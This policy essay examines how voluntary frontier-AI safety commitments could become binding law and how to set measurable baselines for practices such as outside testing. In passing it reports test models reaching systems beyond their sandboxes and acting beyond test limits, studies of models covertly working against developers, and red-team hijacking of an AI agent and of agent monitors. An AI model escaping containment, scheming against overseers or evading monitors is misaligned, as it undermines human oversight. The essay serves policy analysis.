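# Making Voluntary AI Safety Practices Binding, and Choosing the Baseline

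## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what it means to bind them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that no law or contract obliges an AI company to make or keep. Most of the important ones come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 these companies have promised to let outsiders test their models before release, to guard the models against theft, to publish plans for handling dangerous capabilities and, in extreme cases, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. They have carried out some of these promises and are free to drop any of them. Binding a practice means removing that freedom, or at least penalizing companies that use it. The effect depends on which practice is bound, at what level and as of what date, and on how companies behave once they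 know that their promises will be binding.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of the eight items in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The companies agreed to do this in-house and with independent experts for every major release of a model more powerful than any then on the market, with close attention to weapons development, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model), to reward outsiders who report flaws, to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their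 models can and cannot do. The last two items, which are softer, cover research into societal harms and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

The administration described the commitments as only a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, identified a large gap in the commitments, because the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

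Sixteen organisations signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, stressed that the signatories came from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each of them to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. This framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The signatories also agreed to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, clearly enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep it below its threshold.

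They also said their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. The wording does not rule out changes for the worse.

### If-then commitments and the company frameworks

The Seoul thresholds follow a pattern that policy researchers call the if-then commitment. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development until they are.

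In the primer's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person with no special training through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Once a model has this ability, the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A company that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

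It is harder to tell when a model has reached the tripwire than to define the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, basic equipment and some months to try to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it could produce a weapon. Companies therefore test models on easier tasks. If a model answers biology questions worse than a person working without AI help, it probably cannot stand in for an expert adviser. Since such tests only approximate the real danger, a company can also set its trigger early to leave a buffer.

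These commitments are attractive partly for a political reason, which is that someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign the same one. For the second person, it amounts to little more than running some tests. The primer also treats this form of commitment as usable by both companies and regulators, with voluntary adoption serving as a trial run for rules.

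Three companies had frameworks of roughly this kind in 2024. OpenAI graded risk from low to critical and would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. Anthropic matched rising capability levels with stricter security and safeguards, and promised to pause if necessary, a pledge it dropped in February 2026. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but chose mitigations case by case. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 at the Paris summit of February 2025. By the end of that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks.

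### The White House Accord of 2026

The next collective promise followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

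The text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, consists of four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
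- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The National Law Review pointed out that it has no legal force, no penalty and no federal agency supervising it. It leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether the public will see the results. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

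The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required them to. They treated legislation as a possibility, whereas the White House had presented it as the goal three years earlier, in 2023.

After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By the January date, they also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. A company that misses any of these dates can expect embarrassment but no legal consequence.

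### One practice under different rules

Testing of new models by outside experts before public release is a useful example for seeing what binding would add. Developers have promised this repeatedly, with mixed results. Four agreed to it at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, but the following April Politico reported that three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials evaluate new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wider scheme of government review, also voluntary, that a presidential order set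 up in June.

Suppose a hypothetical company's published policy promises at least three weeks of outside testing, but the company gave its latest model four. To bind the company, a law needs a baseline, which is the recorded level of a practice against which later conduct is measured, and a reference date, which is the day or period from which that level is taken. The law could set the baseline at the three weeks promised or the four weeks given. If it chooses three, trade lawyers would call three weeks the company's bound level and four weeks its applied level, and the company could drop the extra week without breaking any rule.

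An enforceable commitment is a promise whose breach lets a named party, such as a regulator or a customer, obtain a penalty, a court order or another legal remedy. A standstill clause forbids falling below the baseline but does not require improvement; in labour and environmental law, where it protects workers or nature, the usual name is non-regression clause. Under a ratchet clause each later improvement becomes the new minimum. Here is how five successive releases by the imaginary company would fare, supposing that each rule is enforceable:

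| Release | Weeks of outside testing | Promise of three weeks | Standstill at four weeks | Ratchet starting from four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | complies | complies | complies |
| B | 6 | complies | complies | complies, and the minimum rises to six |
| C | 5 | complies | complies | breach |
| D | 3 | complies | breach | breach |
| E | 2 | breach | breach | breach |

If the promise were voluntary, the company would have broken it with release E, and others could only complain.

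The column for the promise has a weakness that the table does not show. A company that must keep its current promise can still rewrite it. It could cut the published figure from three weeks to one before release E and then comply. California's SB 53, which lets the state fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, starts from this duty to keep the current promise. A duty not to weaken the promise would rule out such a cut, but someone would then have to judge what counts as weaker. Two weeks with full access to the finished model may well reveal more than four weeks with an early version, and Ee and O'Brien had already asked in 2023 which version outside experts would see.

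A ratchet clause does not quite create a duty to improve, because the company could test for four weeks forever without breaching it. To force an improvement, the law would need a timetable or an external target, such as eight weeks by 2028. The ratchet can even discourage improvement, because choosing to test release B for six weeks would oblige the company to test every later release for at least six. A company that foresees this may prefer to stay at four weeks, an incentive economists call the ratchet effect.

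"Binding" can mean that a company must keep its promise, that it may not weaken the promise, or that it must do better than it promised. People who argue about whether to make AI safety practices binding often have different duties in mind.

### Four views on whether to bind

Those who want to bind existing practices now point to how easily companies retreat from them. In 2018, after employee protests, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. By early 2025 it had withdrawn the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford explains such reversals partly as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than its rivals, so each expects the others to slip. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions of safety frameworks made commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification, and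 that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors', which could let the whole industry loosen its standards together. If commitments weaken in this way, waiting is risky, because a practice that a law could have recorded this year may be gone the next. Some developers have themselves asked for legislation. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would codify recent and pending state laws.

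Defenders of voluntary measures reply that nobody yet knows which measures work. Because the harms are poorly understood and the safeguards are new, a rule written today may lock in the wrong measures. Wildeford, who sees merit on several sides, cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that an environmental law should help. He also describes a better sequence in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on what had worked. The National Law Review similarly warns that technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and therefore argues for a lasting duty to have effective controls and independent tests instead. President Trump's preference for what he called "tremendous self-policing" goes further than these arguments because it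 does not depend on the rules being premature.

Another objection to binding existing practice is that it isn't good enough to preserve. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. On this view, a standstill clause would write a low standard into law, and lawmakers should instead bind companies to standards from outside the industry. The scores alone don't settle the question, because they measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do, and the benchmark comes from industries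 with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues also say that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

The remaining view is that reputation and existing law can largely enforce voluntary safety practices without a new statute. A company that has made a public promise knows that officials, journalists and customers are watching. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, they often look at what comparable companies do. Skipping a precaution that has become common in the industry can therefore count against a company, even one that never promised to take it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration's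 AI task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. But reputation works only while people pay attention, as Wildeford concedes, and a negligence suit normally comes after the damage. He compares AI with the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Lawmakers could learn from that failure because most people were still alive afterwards.

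## Taking stock of what companies promise and what they do

Anyone who wants to make existing safety practices binding, or who objects that they are too weak to be worth binding, has to know what those practices are. For many safety measures, nobody outside the company knows what it actually does. The first step is therefore an inventory, a dated list of measures with the evidence for each.

### The four columns of an inventory

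For each measure, the person compiling the inventory records what the company has published, what it does, the evidence for this, and who else does the same.

The first column needs exact wording and a date, because companies edit their policies. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who had saved only the current policy would see a threshold that no model had met, and would not know that it had changed.

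The second column needs to record who tested a model, which version they tested, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on, so that a person could compare these details across companies and years. It has to be separate from the first column because a company may not always use the safeguards it has published. In the case of the chats in that headline, Anthropic had published its safeguards, but outsiders learned that the filters had been off for contractors only because Anthropic disclosed it.

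A company's own statement is the weakest evidence, a report by an outsider who had access is better, and records that an inspector can examine are better still. Where there is no evidence either way, the entry should be "unknown", since a company may have a good reason for not disclosing a measure.

The last column shows whether a practice is one company's habit or common across the industry. It is also the easiest to fill in incorrectly, because companies use the same words for quite different things.

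### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

The fullest attempt at such an inventory so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2023 White House commitments that sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

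They then looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They read company documents, ran an automated search for each pairing of company and indicator, and checked the links it returned. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

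The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple, which signed almost a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the commitments suited each company's business.

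The differences between commitments matter more for anyone thinking of making them binding. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%, but many got their points because they don't make audio or image models. The average among the eight that do was 83.9%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%.

Companies scored lowest on security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% matches their counts. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two met one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

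Information sharing shows how a vague commitment can produce a perfect score. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum where companies share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

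Scoring companies from public disclosures can make their scores too low or too high. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing publicly about it scores zero, even though the signatories had promised to publish nothing beyond what the commitment on public reporting required. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. A company can also earn a point while doing something else that works against the same goal. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Companies also have considerable control over their scores because they decide what to publish.

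The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that had always tested its models would score the same as one that started testing to meet its commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, signatories publish what they have done to meet it, which would at least give dates for the companies' actions.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

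In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies promise, using twelve safety frameworks. They give a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, one per company and criterion, and they allow partial credit. On whether a company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning something close to one. The median score was zero.

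Their most useful figure for a lawmaker is what they call the peer ceiling, the score for all the best existing commitments combined. The overall figure differs slightly between versions of the paper; in the one with the breakdown below it is 54%, three times the median. The gap varies a lot by subject:

| Part of the framework | Best existing commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
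| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

A law that brought every company up to the best existing promise would therefore change governance the most. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. Most companies scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks, so there would be almost nothing to copy in that area.

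They acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. They also found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about drastic steps like pausing development. A company could keep such a promise without ever pausing.

A simpler comparison from the same month is more favorable to the companies. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and first proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the same twelve companies' documents contain each of nine elements. Safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability appear in all twelve, security for model weights in eleven, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

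All twelve companies express an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which is how METR defines accountability. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero with Stelling and colleagues on involving internal auditors, so such a count can establish little. These counts also go out of date quickly. METR lists Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, but two months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

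### Three practices in the inventory

OpenAI makes a convenient test case because it has made promises about outside testing, weight security and embedded evaluators. Its entries at the end of November 2026 would look roughly like this:

| Practice | What OpenAI has published | What it does | Evidence | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Support for independent testing; agreements with US and UK government institutes | Gives outside testers early and near-final versions of major models | Its own reports and those of the testers | Anthropic regularly; others to varying degrees |
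| Security of model weights | Security controls that depend on a model's capability | Secure research environment and access controls, by its own account | Company statements | Ten other companies promise it; four others had shown some evidence by the end of 2024 |
| Embedded outside evaluators | "Employee-level" access, promised in September 2026 | Four assessments with limited subjects and access | Announcements by the company and the assessors | Anthropic, on broader terms |

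### Outside testing before release

OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed the outside testers of a later model, o3. They were the US and UK government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI wrote that assessors had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. This partly answers Ee and O'Brien's question about which version outside experts would see.

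The testers also publish their own accounts, which makes the third column much stronger. METR lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published that September. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

These entries record that testing happened, but a label such as "tested before release" can cover very different work. In 2025 a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, the team took over the computer the agent was using in about half of its attempts. The test was clearly valuable, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team used its early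 access to understand the system and attacked the product after its release.

Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of such tests. A law that required more outside testing would also have to address how testers contain the model.

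The best like-for-like evidence on which other companies allow outside testing comes from an exercise that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The exercise examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves, so it wasn't pre-release testing in the usual sense, but it shows that four competitors could accept the same outsider in the same month.

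Not all companies follow the practice. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its technical documentation did not mention safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concedes that DeepSeek may have tested the model and kept the results to itself.

At least for the leading US developers, there is enough existing practice to make binding. Several of them already let a named outside group examine a major model before its public release, and the group then publishes something about it. They have no shared standard for how long the testing lasts, which version of the model is tested or which dangers are covered. A legislator could require the outside examination and publication without asking OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything new, but would have to decide on the length, version and dangers.

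### Security of model weights

Companies' promises on securing model weights are more uniform than their promises on testing, but there is far less evidence of what they do. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, all but Naver's commit to securing model weights, usually with stronger protection for more dangerous models.

At the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, only five of the sixteen White House signatories had published anything that counted. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, all among METR's eleven, scored zero. This mismatch means that readers of the public documents cannot tell whether the eleven companies protect their weights well, or equally well. It doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the two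 sets of companies differ and most of the frameworks are more recent than the evidence.

If a law told developers to maintain their current security, each company would be the only party that knew what it had to maintain. The companies' commitments share wording, but for most of these companies the actual practice will remain unknown until someone with a right to see confidential records checks it.

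### Embedded outside evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company with access like an employee's, instead of receiving a finished model to test. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day. Neither company had an agreed standard to work from. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors ten days later, including time to fix findings before publication.

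Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, a commercial partner, as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluation, and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The choice is hard to reconcile with the four requirements for evaluators that Anthropic later listed: financial and operational independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

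The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October comes much closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, so the terms seem to have changed during the negotiations.

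Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described the scheme. Even top-tier evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak through evaluators who also work for its competitors.

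OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* it presented them as a pilot. The best-documented of the four agreements is Apollo's, which can be set beside METR's at Anthropic:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
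| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

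Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The other three agreements each cover different work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers,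 an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, noting that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could choose which staff the assessors met and, in many cases, approve the members of their teams. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October also called the programme a retreat. They have their own quarrel with the company, as two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed in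 CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even so, most of the restrictions they object to are in the programme's published terms.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The assessors also have considerable access by earlier standards. They can receive source code, training data and unreleased models when their work requires it, whereas the outside team that investigated OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face had a total of six days on site.

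Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends on which promise it is judged by. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord and its call for an outside auditor or evaluator. Four assessors may well be enough to meet the accord, but the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, at least in its first phase. Anthropic has substantially delivered the access it promised, to one organisation. There is less evidence of results so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so the two reviews don't show what the embedded team has added.

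A legal duty to "host embedded evaluators" would constrain companies very little, because Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers could satisfy it as easily as METR's at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI do share some narrower practices. METR and Apollo can both publish unfavourable findings and comment on what the company made them leave out, and a legislator could make that a rule for both companies. Another shared practice predates the pledge. In exercises that METR published in March and October 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI let outsiders spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor their AI agents, and the outsiders found new weaknesses both times.

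## Choosing a baseline that can be measured

Suppose a legislator picks outside testing from such an inventory and wants to stop companies from doing less of it. "Less" could mean fewer days, fewer models, a smaller team of testers or worse results, and a company that does less by one of these measures can usually point to another that it has kept up. A usable baseline specifies in advance which measures count.

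### What a baseline has to fix

Take an invented company that gives outside experts 10 working days to test its new model before release, and releases nothing else that year. Turning this into a baseline takes seven decisions, which a drafter might make as follows:

| Decision | The drafter's choice |
|---|---|
| Practice | Testing for dangerous capabilities by experts from outside the company, before release |
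| Unit | Working days |
| Scope | Each new model |
| Reference date | The day the company released this year's model |
| Measuring method | Count from the day testers receive a near-final version until their access ends or the model goes on sale, whichever comes first |
| Keeper of the data | The testers keep a log and send a copy to the regulator |
| Rule for recalculation | If the counting method changes, recount old and new figures alike |

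Some of these choices leave gaps. The baseline is ten working days whether the company admits one tester or eight, so the company could shrink the team and still meet it. Counting tester-days would prevent this, but then the company could meet the baseline by admitting twenty people for half a day. The scope covers new models but not updates to existing ones. And if the company kept the log, rather than the testers, a regulator would have to trust the company's figure, as with the security of model weights.

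### Four kinds of baseline

A year later, the company releases a far more capable model and again gives outside experts 10 working days. It also releases three updates to the older model that no outsider has tested. Whether it has regressed depends on what the baseline records:

| Kind of baseline | First year | Second year | Has the company regressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | The policy promises 10 days for each new model | Same wording, and the company kept to it | No |
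| Actual practice | Outsiders tested the only release | Outsiders tested one release in four | Yes |
| Measured outcome | Of 10 serious flaws known six months after the model's release, testers had found 8 beforehand | Of 18 such flaws in the new model, testers had found 9 | Yes |
| Effort scaled to capability | 10 days for a model that can do two-hour tasks alone | 10 days for a model that can do eight-hour tasks alone, when the rule requires 20 | Yes |

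The last row assumes a rule that adds five days of testing for each doubling in the length of task a model can complete alone. An increase from two hours to eight is two doublings, so the requirement rises from 10 days to 20.

Published text is the easiest baseline to record, since anyone can save a company's policy and compare it with the next version. It is also the most lenient baseline here, because the policy promised testing only for new models. A drafter who relies on the text adopts the company's vague wording along with it. Stelling and colleagues add that unless a company logs its changes and gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision adapts a commitment to new circumstances or weakens it. A text is a better baseline when it states how much risk the company will accept, because outsiders can then see any later increase, but the companies' frameworks are especially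 weak on this point. Trade negotiators face much the same choice between text and practice when they distinguish bound from applied tariffs.

A baseline of actual practice catches the untested updates. The company might reply that it had no practice of testing updates because it had not released any, which would be a fair defence if the updates only fixed bugs. But an update can also give a model new abilities, and people use the updated version. The better scope is therefore every release that changes what the model can do, although someone then has to decide which updates those are.

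Outcomes are closest to the law's purpose. In the example, the testers found more flaws in the second year than in the first, but they missed half of the flaws known six months later. That share can only be calculated months afterward, and it counts only flaws that somebody has found, so a company could improve its score by making flaws harder for others to discover. The score could also worsen while the company's conduct stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may need updating even if a model does not change, because attackers find new methods. Outcomes are probably a better baseline for safeguards that a regulator can test on demand, for example by measuring how often a filter blocks a fixed set of dangerous requests.

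Only the scaled baseline requires more testing because the second model is more capable, but nobody knows the right formula for scaling. If testing had to grow in proportion to the length of the tasks, the company would have had to test for 40 days. But 10 days might have been enough if its testers had acquired tools that made them four times as fast. The formula also needs a measure of capability, and a company that supplies this measure has a reason to keep it low.

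For outside testing, actual practice is probably the best baseline to start with, because testers can log it now, before anyone agrees on a formula. Its main weakness is that it counts 10 days as equal protection for every model, however capable, so a law that used it would need a way to revisit the number.

### How companies can game the reference date

So far the example has had only one earlier value to compare with. Suppose that a law against regression sets a cut-off date, and that another invented company tested its last three models before that date for 12, 10 and then 6 days. The law could use the latest value (6 days), the average (9⅓) or the best (12) as the baseline.

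The latest value describes what the company does now. The evidence is recent, and the company cannot complain that the law holds it to a practice it gave up long ago for good reasons. But the company may have cut its testing to 6 days because it expected the law. If it had kept testing for 12 days throughout, all three methods would have given a baseline of 12. With the latest value as the baseline, the cuts therefore let the company test every future model for 6 fewer days.

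With the average, the same cuts save the company only 2⅔ days. The company can still lower its baseline by cutting early, but each cut lowers it by less. Averaging also reduces the influence of one odd release, and averaging over a longer period reduces it further.

The best value removes this gain altogether, and the company has shown it can achieve it. But it may be a fluke. Perhaps the testers got 12 days only because the launch was delayed for some other reason. The best value is also hardest on a company that once did more than its rivals, so it is the most likely of the three to produce the ratchet effect.

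A drafter can avoid much of this by ending the reference period before the proposal became public. If the bill appeared after the 10-day release, the baseline would be the average of the first two releases, 11 days, and the later cut to 6 would not lower it. This seems the fairest method where good records of the earlier period exist.

Setting the baseline at a past date stops companies from changing their conduct to influence it, but whoever chooses the date can still pick a convenient year. A year with a low baseline helps a company that must meet a minimum, while a year with a high one helps a polluter that promises a percentage cut.

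### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in February 1991 to see whether voluntary promises could reduce pollution faster than regulation alone. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Factories already had to report these releases, in pounds, to a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory, so the agency began with a unit, a scope and several years of data. A regulator would have less to start with for outside testing of AI models.

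According to EPA (1999), factories released 1,496 million pounds of the 17 chemicals in 1988, including what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The total was 748 million pounds in 1994, so the programme reached its 50% goal a year early, and 672 million in 1995, which was 55% below 1988. But the total had already fallen to 1,265 million by 1990, before the programme existed. With a 1990 baseline, the reduction by 1995 was only 47%. The programme would have missed its final goal by about 40 million pounds, and it would have missed the 1992 goal as well, with a cut of 29% instead of 33%.

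GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), an audit for Congress, made a similar point while the programme was still running. About 40% of the reductions up to 1992 had happened before the launch, and about 26% came from companies that had not joined.

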